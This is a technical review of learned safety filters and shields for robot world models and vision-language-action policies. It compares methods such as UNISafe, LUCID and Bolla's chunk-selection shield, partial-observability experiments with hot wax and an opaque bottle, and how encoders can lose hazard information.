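A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in all. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

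In familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the pessimistic filter prevented many failures, while the original filter and ACoFi prevented few. When the world model received images that were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the pessimistic filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. The fixed replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because they contain no policy that could get stuck between interventions.

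The pessimistic filter took 39.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other three. Its search for the worst latent more than doubles the computation time, but each step still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 decisions a second.

A more basic limitation is that the ball can grow only after the forecast has gone wrong. The car had several steps between entering the slippery zone and reaching the obstacle. If the zone had begun right in front of the obstacle, the filter might have reacted too late. The distance between latents also measures how wrong a forecast is, but doesn't show which part of the scene is wrong. *MEND* (2026) uses latents that describe an image patch by patch and reports that hallucinations become more concentrated in particular patches as they grow. Its method corrects only the suspicious patches, or saves the bad forecasts to retrain the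 model.

### Preparing for errors in advance

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) makes the filter cautious during training. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera doesn't show. If the recordings include both outcomes, a world model can learn to give each a probability. An ordinary latent filter then scores the action by its average safety value, which may be positive even when a bad outcome is quite likely.

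In their method, LUCID, a second network acts as an opponent during training. It changes the world model's forecast to make the outcome as bad as possible, while the backup policy learns to keep the egg safe anyway:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of min over f of E[V(z′)] }

Here f is a forecast that the opponent may choose, and E[V(z′)] is the average safety value of the next latent z′ under that forecast. The opponent must keep f close to the world model's forecast in KL divergence, and the resulting latents must resemble the training data. Conformal calibration sets both limits.

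The second restriction, that latents resemble the training data, is essential. In a test with a car that random disturbances pushed off course, LUCID misclassified 2% of the safe states as unsafe. Without this restriction, the figure rose to 76%, because the opponent could produce accidents that can't happen. With both restrictions, LUCID's failure rate in this test was 2.1%, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary filter.

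A simulated arm then had to slide one block onto another, with the block's mass, friction and bounciness varying between runs. With one policy, replacing the ordinary filter with LUCID cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 45% to 73%. When Seo and Bajcsy kept the physics fixed, failures still fell from 39% to 18%, so LUCID can also compensate for gaps in what the cameras show and for errors in the model.

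In the test with a real egg, Seo and Bajcsy put different kinds of tape on the spatula to vary the friction. They replayed 50 recorded runs on each of three surfaces, and LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the opponent can only use outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. If no recording contains a slippery zone, LUCID would probably not prepare the car for one, whereas Cao and Bansal's filter can react once the car starts to slide.

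*Pixels to Proofs* replaces the switch between two policies with a planner. A network estimates how large the forecast error could be in each direction of the latent space, and conformal calibration scales this estimate into an error region. The planner calculates how errors at each step would carry over to later ones and how far the robot could correct them. This gives a tube of latents around the planned path, and the planner searches for a path whose whole tube lies in the region that a classifier labels safe.

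As in *RECREG*, the designers divide the total risk among the steps. A 5% chance of leaving the tube over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, and they need at least 399 held-out transitions to set a finite threshold at that rate.

In a simulated task, two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The planner avoided the obstacle in every run and reached the goal in 89% of runs. Versions without the tube avoided the obstacle in 69% to 78% of runs, and a latent safety filter did so in 37%. When a gripper had to keep a cube below 9 cm, the planner succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 22% to 28% for the versions without the tube. The latent filter broke the height rule in every run, which suggests that it had not learned the rule. The versions without the tube are therefore a more informative comparison.

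The planner took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, too slow for an arm that makes 15 decisions a second. A test with a real rope used the planner without its safety tubes, so the evidence that the tubes offer protection comes only from simulation.

### What each guarantee covers

All five methods come with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantees limit different things:

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Main condition |
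|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | How often familiar transitions exceed the disagreement threshold | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| ACoFi | The long-run share of steps at which the policy's action leads to a learned safety value below the threshold | None on how the data change over time |
| Pessimistic filter | The share of steps at which the forecast error exceeds the ball's radius | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
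| LUCID | The chance that a real transition falls outside the calibrated limits during a run | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| *Pixels to Proofs* | The chance that the latent leaves the planned tube | New forecast errors resemble the calibration errors, and the tube calculation is correct |

None of these guarantees limits the number of accidents. UNISafe's guarantee covers false alarms, not missed dangerous transitions. The tube in *Pixels to Proofs* can contain every latent that occurs and still include an accident that the classifier fails to recognise. The tube's guarantee does not account for the classifier's own calibrated error rate.

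The pessimistic filter's guarantee can also be weak. With the vase settings, it allows the forecast error to exceed the ball's radius in up to 30% plus 17/T of steps, with 95% confidence. That is 47 steps in a run of T = 100. The tomato settings allow 45% plus 17/T, with only 75% confidence. The test results are therefore better evidence for the filter than its guarantee is.

Cao and Bansal note that if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements, new runs may not resemble them, because the backup policy produces such movements. LUCID has a similar problem during training because its opponent, by design, steers the simulated runs away from the data used to set LUCID's limits.

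## When the camera does not show the danger: hot wax and an opaque bottle

A world model can predict every camera image correctly and still miss a danger that the images don't show. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), later retitled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't show whether harm is happening now. Wax in a pan, for example, can look the same at safe and dangerous temperatures. In a prediction gap, the harm is easy to see once it happens, but the earlier images don't show that it is coming. Rice spilled from an opaque bottle is visible on the table, but the bottle looks the same full or empty until someone tilts it.

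### Avoiding the sight of failure

In the wax experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could only move it up or down. The task policy kept the pan where it was, so the backup policy had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs with a colour camera and a thermal camera while a person steered the arm. They labelled a moment as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the thermal image exceeded 0.75 (about 77 °C). They used these runs to train two latent safety filters, one on colour images alone and the other on both colour and thermal images.

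Each filter then ran 20 times. The filter with the thermal camera lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17 runs (85%). Each run ended when the arm lifted the pan or when the filter's own classifier reported a failure. The 85% therefore measures how often the backup policy did the wrong thing, and in some of those runs the wax may not have overheated.

A filter learned such behaviour in a simulation where a vehicle heats up on a hot plate and has to leave before it burns. Colour images show the burns only after the vehicle has left the plate, so a filter given only colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it burned without the burns being visible. When the filter also received thermal images, it learned to accelerate off the plate.

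The safety equation explains the difference. Suppose the classifier gives a burnt vehicle a margin of −0.5 and one that looks unburnt +0.5. Every vehicle on the plate looks unburnt, so staying there is worth +0.5 at every step. If 60% of the recorded vehicles turned out to be burnt when they left, leaving has an average value of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The backup policy stays because that has the higher value. The calculation is correct, but the margin measures visible burns instead of heat.

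### How much an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a way to detect an estimation gap before anyone relies on the filter. Let Y be the label, safe or unsafe, and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y | X) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

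Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. For example, if half of all situations are unsafe, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong for every image, about 0.47 bits remain, so the image removes only about 53% of the original uncertainty.

Nobody can compute H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues used a classifier's average loss in its place. They froze the world model's image encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the encoder's output. The loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the score calculated from it is a lower bound. For the wax, the normalised score was 0.221 with colour images, 0.801 with thermal images and 0.853 with both.

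Accuracy shows the difference between the sensors less clearly than mutual information does. With the simulated vehicle, the linear classifier was right for 86% of the colour images and 98% of the thermal ones, while the mutual-information scores were 0.182 and 0.909. About 70% of the situations were safe, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" would be right about 70% of the time.

The wax scores come from only four recorded runs set aside for the final measurement. A low score could mean that the image lacks the information or that the encoder discarded it. An additional sensor helps in the first case, but in the second the encoder has to change.

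### A thermal camera for training only

A robot may not need a thermal camera after training. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal images too. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 80%.

The mutual-information score of this model's encoder was only 0.15, since no training can add information to a colour image. Its forecasts were much better than one would expect from that score. In a second diagnostic, Kim and colleagues gave the world model the start of a recorded run and the actions that followed, but no further images. The model predicted 16 steps, a classifier labelled the predicted outcome safe or unsafe, and the researchers compared this label with the actual outcome. The F1 score was 0.943,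 close to the 0.986 of the model that also received thermal images.

Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from better latents or better forecasts. Memory may explain part of the improvement. The mutual-information score uses one image at a time, but the model's latent also summarises earlier images and actions, so it could reflect how long the pan has been over the heat.

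The filter that used thermal images only in training learned to lift the pan, but its timing was less consistent than that of the filter with a thermal camera. The filter with the camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), just below the failure threshold of 0.75. The filter without it intervened at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

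*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) describes a Dreamer-style agent that also learns with information available only during training, and reports that the agent significantly outperforms existing methods for safe reinforcement learning.

### Is the bottle full?

In the second experiment, a diffusion policy tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. One world model used only camera images, and the other also used a touch sensor, which helps reveal whether the bottle contains rice. The model-predictive shield predicted the result of each 16-step action chunk and allowed the chunk only if the highest predicted probability of a spill was below a threshold. If the chunk was allowed, the arm carried out the first eight actions before the next check. Otherwise, the backup policy held the bottle still.

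On the 16-step forecast test, the camera-only model and the model with touch had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.988 and 0.991, probably because most of the recorded moments were easy to judge. When the models disagreed about the outcome, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. An average over all situations can therefore hide a difference in how well the models predict.

In 50 further runs, the policy tilted a full bottle and spilled rice. For many of the action chunks that caused these spills, the camera-only model predicted a lower probability of failure than the model with touch did. Although the camera-only model could detect spilled rice, it could not predict from the images that a particular bottle would spill.

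Kim and colleagues responded by making the shield more cautious. For each of the 50 spills, they recorded the highest spill probability the model had predicted for the action chunk that caused it. They then used conformal calibration to set a threshold at which the shield would miss at most 12% of spills. That threshold is the sixth-lowest recorded probability, because 6/51 is just under 12%. It was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the camera-only model, so the camera-only model had given six real spills a probability of about 0.02 or less.

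Each shield then checked 50 attempts to tilt a full bottle and 50 attempts to tilt an empty one:

| Bottle | Model | Shield allowed the pour | Shield stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Camera only | 7 | 43 |
| Full | Camera and touch | 7 | 43 |
| Empty | Camera only | 9 | 41 |
| Empty | Camera and touch | 30 | 20 |

Both shields missed 14% of the spills, close to the permitted 12%. The camera-only shield did this by stopping most pours. It allowed 14% of the pours from a full bottle and 18% from an empty one, so it hardly distinguished between them. Calibration cannot supply the missing information, but it prevents the shield from classifying a pour as safe just because the camera shows no danger.

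A robot can sometimes rely on information it received earlier. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) gives the example of a robot that cannot observe its altitude directly and has to avoid a wall. It passes a beacon that reports the altitude with an unknown error. No rule based only on the current observation is safe, but the robot can store the beacon's reading, adjust it for each later movement, and choose actions that are safe for every possible error. A kitchen robot could similarly remember seeing someone fill the bottle.

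The robot can also look for the information before it acts. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) presents a method for choosing observations that reduce uncertainty about future safety when sensing is limited. In the bottle example, the robot might look inside before tilting it.

### What the encoder throws away

Extra sensors don't help if the encoder discards what they measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a latent may retain enough to reconstruct images or earn rewards but still lose the information needed to predict a hazard, and that a detail with no effect on reward may still affect safety.

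World models that learn only by predicting the next latent are especially prone to this problem, as Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. Suppose a system has two quantities and, without any action, the first halves at every step while the second doubles. If the encoder keeps only the first, the model can predict the next latent perfectly, as half the current one plus the effect of the action. The training loss then reaches its minimum even though the latent contains no information about the quantity that grows out of control. The training term usually added to stop all latents from becoming identical doesn't prevent this, because the first quantity varies enough to satisfy it.

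Toso and colleagues add another training task, in which the model infers the actions the robot took between the first and last latents of a sequence. They prove that, for linear systems, an encoder must keep everything those actions can influence to make this possible. The proof doesn't cover features of the scene that the robot cannot change.

### One latent for a safe and an unsafe situation

Mootz and colleagues describe how such a loss affects a shield. Suppose two situations share a latent and the policy proposes the same action in both, but the action is safe in the first and hazardous in the second. Any shield that receives only the latent and the action has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer. It therefore either blocks a safe action in the first situation or misses the hazard in the second.

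A classifier, learned safety value or forecast-error monitor that depends only on the latent and the action cannot distinguish situations that the encoder maps to the same latent. If two situations produce identical observations, every encoder maps them to the same latent, so only more information can separate them. If the observations differ but the encoder has dropped the difference, a second encoder can recover it.

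A strict rule would count a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and shows how guarantees for a latent can then carry over to the real system. But with a poor encoder, very few latents, or none, may count as safe.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole and has to stay on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed, so the latent state doesn't show how close the cart is to the end of the track. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its own state and the push on the cart, so the latent model can still predict it exactly.

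In two simulated runs, the pole starts at the same slight tilt. One cart starts at rest at the centre of the track, and the other starts 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents and the controller's commands are identical throughout. Yet the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second leaves it at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A filter that becomes more cautious when its forecasts fail would not distinguish between the runs.

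Hidden information is less harmful when the hidden quantity settles down by itself, because a fixed safety margin can then be enough. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the safety level computed from the latent is 0.5, and the hidden quantity can reduce the true level by at most 0.4, so at least 0.1 remains. If the hidden quantity grows without limit, and safety keeps falling as it grows, no fixed margin is large enough.

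They also trained 30 ordinary encoders for the cart and 30 that also had to make its position readable from the latent. The latent model's average error was slightly larger for the second group (1.29, compared with 0.96), but the estimated loss of safety between situations with similar latents had a median of only 0.032, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary encoders. The latent model's accuracy therefore could not be used to identify which encoders had kept the safety information. All these encoders received the cart's true state instead of images, so the result is a clean test of the theory but weaker evidence about camera-based shields.

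### Counting the refusals a latent forces

Engineers usually can't access the true state, but they may have recordings of transitions, each labeled with its outcome. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues use such recordings to measure how conservative a shield must be when it relies on a given latent. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the researchers group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition.

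Consider a recording with 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision needed to catch every hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | allow |
| B | 15 | 0 | allow |
| C | 40 | 1 | refuse |
| D | 20 | 9 | refuse |

Cells C and D contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. Any shield that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. The proof takes three steps:

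1. The shield has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, because allowing the cell would allow the hazard.
2. Refusing a cell also refuses all the safe transitions in it.
3. The refused safe transitions therefore include everything in cells C and D, which is 60 out of 100.

A shield that refuses exactly these two cells reaches the bound, so no higher bound is possible. A single hazard can force many refusals, and the one in cell C accounts for 40 of the 60. A shield allowed to miss that hazard, which is 10% of the total, would have to refuse only 20% of the safe transitions.

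### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and speed, so the block appears only in the images. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, straight away or during the braking that follows.

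In the first design, the labels train only a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. In the second, they also help train the world model. In the third, they train a separate safety encoder, while the planner still uses the original world model.

An earlier study, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared frozen vision networks with networks fine-tuned while training the safety filter. Fine-tuning substantially improved collision avoidance, but it also changed the latents, so a world model trained to predict the old latents no longer worked with the new ones. Keeping the two encoders separate lets the filter learn its own latents without affecting the planner.

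For the comparison, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into 9, and calibrated every filter to miss 2% of hazards:

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
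| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters had a calibrated miss rate of about 2% across all hazards, but most of the misses could fall on one kind of hazard. The third column shows that the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards that only the block caused.

A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116, so it was wrong about one scene in each pair. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

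The ordinary world model had already received the additional training that Toso and colleagues propose. The ball's pushes cannot move the block, which is probably why the encoder could drop it and still infer the actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little, and the filter using the resulting latent distinguished the scenes in only 10% of the pairs.

The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals without any filter, so the separate encoder prevented collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. Without a filter, 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall collisions to 1% or less, but they stopped the planner from finishing in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

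The overlap figures depend on the size of the cells. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent groups to 200, the overlap for the separate encoder fell to 37%. If each cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same cell size, but it doesn't predict how many actions a real filter will refuse. The calibrated filters could refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and because the filters were allowed to miss some hazards.

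All these results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, and each of the first two designs had only one training run. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, but a planner chooses actions to reach a goal, so the 2% limit on missed hazards doesn't formally cover the planner's proposals.

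## Choosing a safe action among a robot policy's own proposals

The shields described so far check one proposed action. If it looks unsafe, they switch to a backup policy or search for a nearby alternative. VLA policies usually generate actions partly at random, so the same images and instruction can produce many different action chunks. If the first chunk would knock over a cup, another might not. A shield can instead draw several chunks from the policy, predict the outcome of each and let the robot carry out a safe one.

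Choosing among a policy's proposals works only if the predictor can tell the outcomes of similar action chunks apart. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how accurate the predictor has to be. The study's robot works in a simulator, and an exact copy of that simulator serves as an error-free world model. Bolla then replaced the copy with learned models, or gave it slightly wrong object positions, and recorded how much safety was lost.

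### Sixteen proposals and an exact copy of the state

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout of the objects, and LIBERO-10 has tasks that take several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it. LIBERO counts a run as a success if the robot reaches the goal, even if it knocks things over on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds safety rules to the existing tasks. Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, fifteen completed more than 90% of the tasks but still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs.

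Bolla uses a selection of these rules. A run is unsafe if any of the following happens:

- an object that has no part in the task moves more than 5 mm;
- a contact force exceeds 200 newtons;
- the arm collides with itself;
- a carried object tilts more than 15° (30° in LIBERO-10).

Fan and colleagues chose 5 mm to separate a push from a touch, and 15° as a cautious threshold for when something might spill. They took the force limit from a standard for robots that work next to people. These thresholds identify careless movements, which don't always cause damage. The force rule is the least reliable, because the simulator calculates contact only once per step and smooths out brief impacts.

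Each chunk contains ten actions and covers half a second. The robot carries out the first five, and then the policy proposes again. At each of these decisions, Bolla's shield works as follows:

1. It saves the simulator's state, simulates the policy's first chunk and restores the state.
2. If the chunk breaks no rule, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise the shield simulates 15 more chunks from the policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.
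4. If all 16 chunks break a rule, the shield also simulates two fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other also moves it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object outside the task. A fallback replaces the chosen chunk if it breaks fewer rules.

No model could predict the outcomes of these chunks better than the simulator. But the shield predicts only half a second ahead and has no safety value for what happens after that, so it can accept a chunk that leads into the unsafe set.

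### What a perfect predictor gains

Bolla tested three existing VLA policies, called π0.5, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, and paired each run with the shield with a run without it. Besides LIBERO, the tests include LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions of the LIBERO tasks, and three kitchen tasks from another simulated collection, RoboCasa. The gain is the increase in the share of safe runs, in percentage points:

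| Policy | Tasks | Pairs of runs | Gain | Runs made safe / made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 | 46 / 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 | 50 / 3 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 | 64 / 1 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 | 122 / 7 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 | 74 / 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, Spatial | 210 | 15.7 | 33 / 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, 10 | 210 | 25.7 | 55 / 1 |
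| π0.5 | RoboCasa, three tasks | 107 | 30.8 | 33 / 0 |

With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, although the shield replaced the policy's first chunk at only 4.9% of decisions. The RoboCasa figure is the largest but the least certain. One task, placing a mug in a coffee machine, accounts for 24 of the 33 runs made safe, and π0.5 completed that task in only 8.5% of its unshielded runs. Most of the RoboCasa gain therefore comes from runs that the policy would have failed anyway.

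The shield changed task success most for π0.5 on LIBERO-10, where the success rate fell from 88% to 83%. In the other seven comparisons, the rate changed by less than three percentage points. The share of runs that were both safe and successful still rose on LIBERO-10, from 62.0% to 81.5%, because many of the successful runs without the shield had broken a rule.

An alternative is to train the policy to be safer, which requires no simulator while the robot is working. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe. Its share of safe runs on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate hardly changed. This safety gain is about half the gain from the shield for the same policy and tasks, though the two studies used different test runs.

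### Recognising danger and choosing an action

Without a simulator, a shield could use a critic that estimates the probability that a chunk breaks a rule. Researchers usually judge such critics by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect critic scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

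The result depends on which cases the critic has to compare. Suppose a policy proposes four chunks in each of three situations, and two critics score them:

| Situation | Safe chunks | Unsafe chunks | Critic A, all chunks | Critic B, safe chunks | Critic B, unsafe chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper far from any cup | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Gripper next to a cup | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
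| Gripper between two cups | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Critic A's score depends only on the situation, not the chunk. With 4 unsafe and 8 safe chunks, there are 32 pairs to compare. The unsafe chunk next to the cup scores higher than 4 safe chunks and ties with 3, which counts as 5.5. Each of the three unsafe chunks between the two cups scores higher than 7 safe chunks and ties with 1, which counts as 7.5, or 22.5 in total. The pooled AUROC is therefore high, at (5.5 + 22.5) / 32 = 0.875. But when the gripper is between the cups, critic A gives all four chunks the same score, so its scores can't identify the safe one. Within any single situation, its AUROC is 0.5.

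Critic B always gives the safe chunks in a situation lower scores than the unsafe ones, so its AUROC within a situation is 1. Its pooled AUROC is only 11/32, or 0.34, because it rates the most dangerous situation as the least dangerous. Critic B would be useless as an alarm but would always choose a safe chunk if there was one. A shield needs to decide both when to intervene and what the robot should do instead.

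Bolla trained six critics on 46,202 decisions, for which the simulator had labelled all 16 chunks. Five critics received the chunk, together with exact object positions, images or the policy's internal features. Their pooled AUROC ranged from 0.778 to 0.864. The sixth received only the state, like critic A, and also scored 0.864. Within single decisions, the first five scored only 0.551 to 0.560. Training one of them specifically to rank the chunks of a decision made no difference.

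The critics had still learned something about actions. At 104 test decisions where the first chunk was unsafe but another was safe, the best critic picked a safe chunk 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice and 100% for a choice made using the simulator.

The critics may also have had too little of the right training data. A critic can learn to rank only from contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe chunks. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions were contested, and all of those came from one policy. When Bolla increased the share of contested decisions used for retraining from a quarter to all of them, ranking improved slightly, but the critics didn't pick safe chunks measurably more often. Giving the contested decisions more weight didn't help either. The study therefore shows that a high pooled AUROC is no evidence of ranking ability, but it leaves open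 whether a critic trained on many more contested decisions could rank well.

### Models that predict positions, latents and video

The critics output a danger score directly. Bolla also tested three models that predict what will happen, then applied the safety rules to their predictions. One was a small network that predicts the positions of the objects and the gripper. Its AUROC within decisions was 0.571 for the rule about moved objects. Another predicted latents from the DINOv2 vision network, like the world model in the bag-of-sweets filter. It scored 0.46 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.45 on LIBERO-10, no better than guessing.

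The third was *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which NVIDIA and Stanford researchers built from a video-generation model. One network produces an action chunk, the camera images expected after it, and a value estimating the chance that the task succeeds. The robot can draw several chunks, predict the resulting images for each, and carry out the chunk with the highest value. On two difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot, this raised the average score by 12.5 points. The method needed further training on 648 recorded runs because the demonstrations showed only successes. Choosing each chunk took about 5 seconds.

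Predicting whether a bystanding object will move by a few millimetres turned out to be harder. For objects that the robot disturbed, the predicted images gave a final position with a median error of 6.5 mm. Simply assuming that the object would stay where it was gave 5.8 mm. Bolla then used the predicted images to choose a chunk at 26 contested decisions where the first chunk was unsafe:

| Information used for the choice | Share of decisions with a safe choice |
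|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 34% |
| Images predicted by Cosmos Policy | 42% |
| True future images | 65% |
| True future positions from the simulator | 81% |

Even choosing by the true positions doesn't make every run safe, because a chunk that moves no object can still break the force or tilt rule. The gap between true images and true positions comes from reading positions off a picture, so perfect video wouldn't remove it. Choosing by the model's own value lowered the share of safe runs by 1 point, which could be chance. The value estimates task success, so there was no particular reason to expect it to favour safe chunks.

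Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, suggest why a model can predict well on average and still rank actions badly. They split the prediction error into a part that all candidate actions share and a part that differs between actions. For example, a model that places a cup 5 mm too far left for every action has a large average error but may still rank the actions correctly. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs improved the ranking more than correcting the shared part. In a separate test that carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so neither part always matters more.

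Learned models sometimes rank actions well. In *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026), a model of a ball pushed by jets of fluid largely reproduced the simulator's ranking of 16 similar action sequences, though in a much narrower setting than a table full of objects. Ranking can also depend on how actions are represented. In *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models* (2026), a model ordered pairs of actions correctly 48% of the time when it received them in fixed room coordinates, and 73% of the time when they were relative to the object's surface. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) compares two models with similar errors in the predicted state. On a task with a peg, one was about 48% more accurate at predicting how the outcome changes with the action.

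### A few millimetres of error

A robot outside a simulator has to estimate where objects are before it can simulate anything. To measure how exact these estimates must be, Bolla randomly shifted every object the robot wasn't touching before each simulation. On LIBERO-Spatial, with a median shift of 2.35 mm, the simulation still distinguished unsafe first chunks from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, compared with 100% without the shift and 28% for a random choice. These percentages come from just 18 decisions.

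In complete runs, a median shift of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurs because the rule about moved objects measures distance from where an object started. If the shift puts a cup 6 mm from its starting point, the rule looks broken before the robot does anything, and the simulation can't detect a new violation. When Bolla limited the shift's effect to the predicted motion, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

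The shield did worse with real position estimators than their median errors suggest. A network that reads positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task. The shield kept 6.5 percentage points more of its gain under random shifts of about the same median size than it did with the network's estimates. The network's errors were less even, with one in ten exceeding 3.4 mm for those objects and 19.5 mm for the objects the robot was handling. At a quarter of the decisions, the network's estimates made a rule look already broken, so the shield did not intervene. FoundationPose, a system that tracks the position and orientation of objects, had median errors below 1.3 mm on LIBERO-Spatial. With its estimates, the simulation found a safe chunk in only about 8 of the 26 cases in which the true positions had led to one.

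Choosing a safe action requires accurate friction estimates as well as accurate positions. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction reduced the share of safe choices to between 64% and 69%, whereas a median position error of 9.42 mm reduced it to 82%.

### When none of the proposals is safe

A policy's proposals often share the same fault. Bolla found no safe action chunk among 64 proposals at 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, and at 44% of such decisions on LIBERO-10. Drawing more proposals rarely helps. At 106 decisions where all 16 chunks were unsafe, a new set contained a safe one in 6% of cases. Holding the arm still before drawing the new set raised this to 66%, and moving the arm first raised it to 76%.

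Such cases call for a fallback, and the fallbacks turned out to matter more than the ranking. Bolla ran each part of the shield alone with π0.5. The gains in percentage points were:

| Shield | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 | 20.0 |
| Ranking only | 5.7 | 14.0 |

The fallback-only version doesn't rank the policy's chunks. If the first chunk is unsafe, it immediately tries the two lifting motions. The differences between its results and the full shield's are small enough to be due to chance. Ranking seemed to preserve slightly more task success on LIBERO-10, where success fell by 5 points with the full shield and by 7 with fallbacks only.

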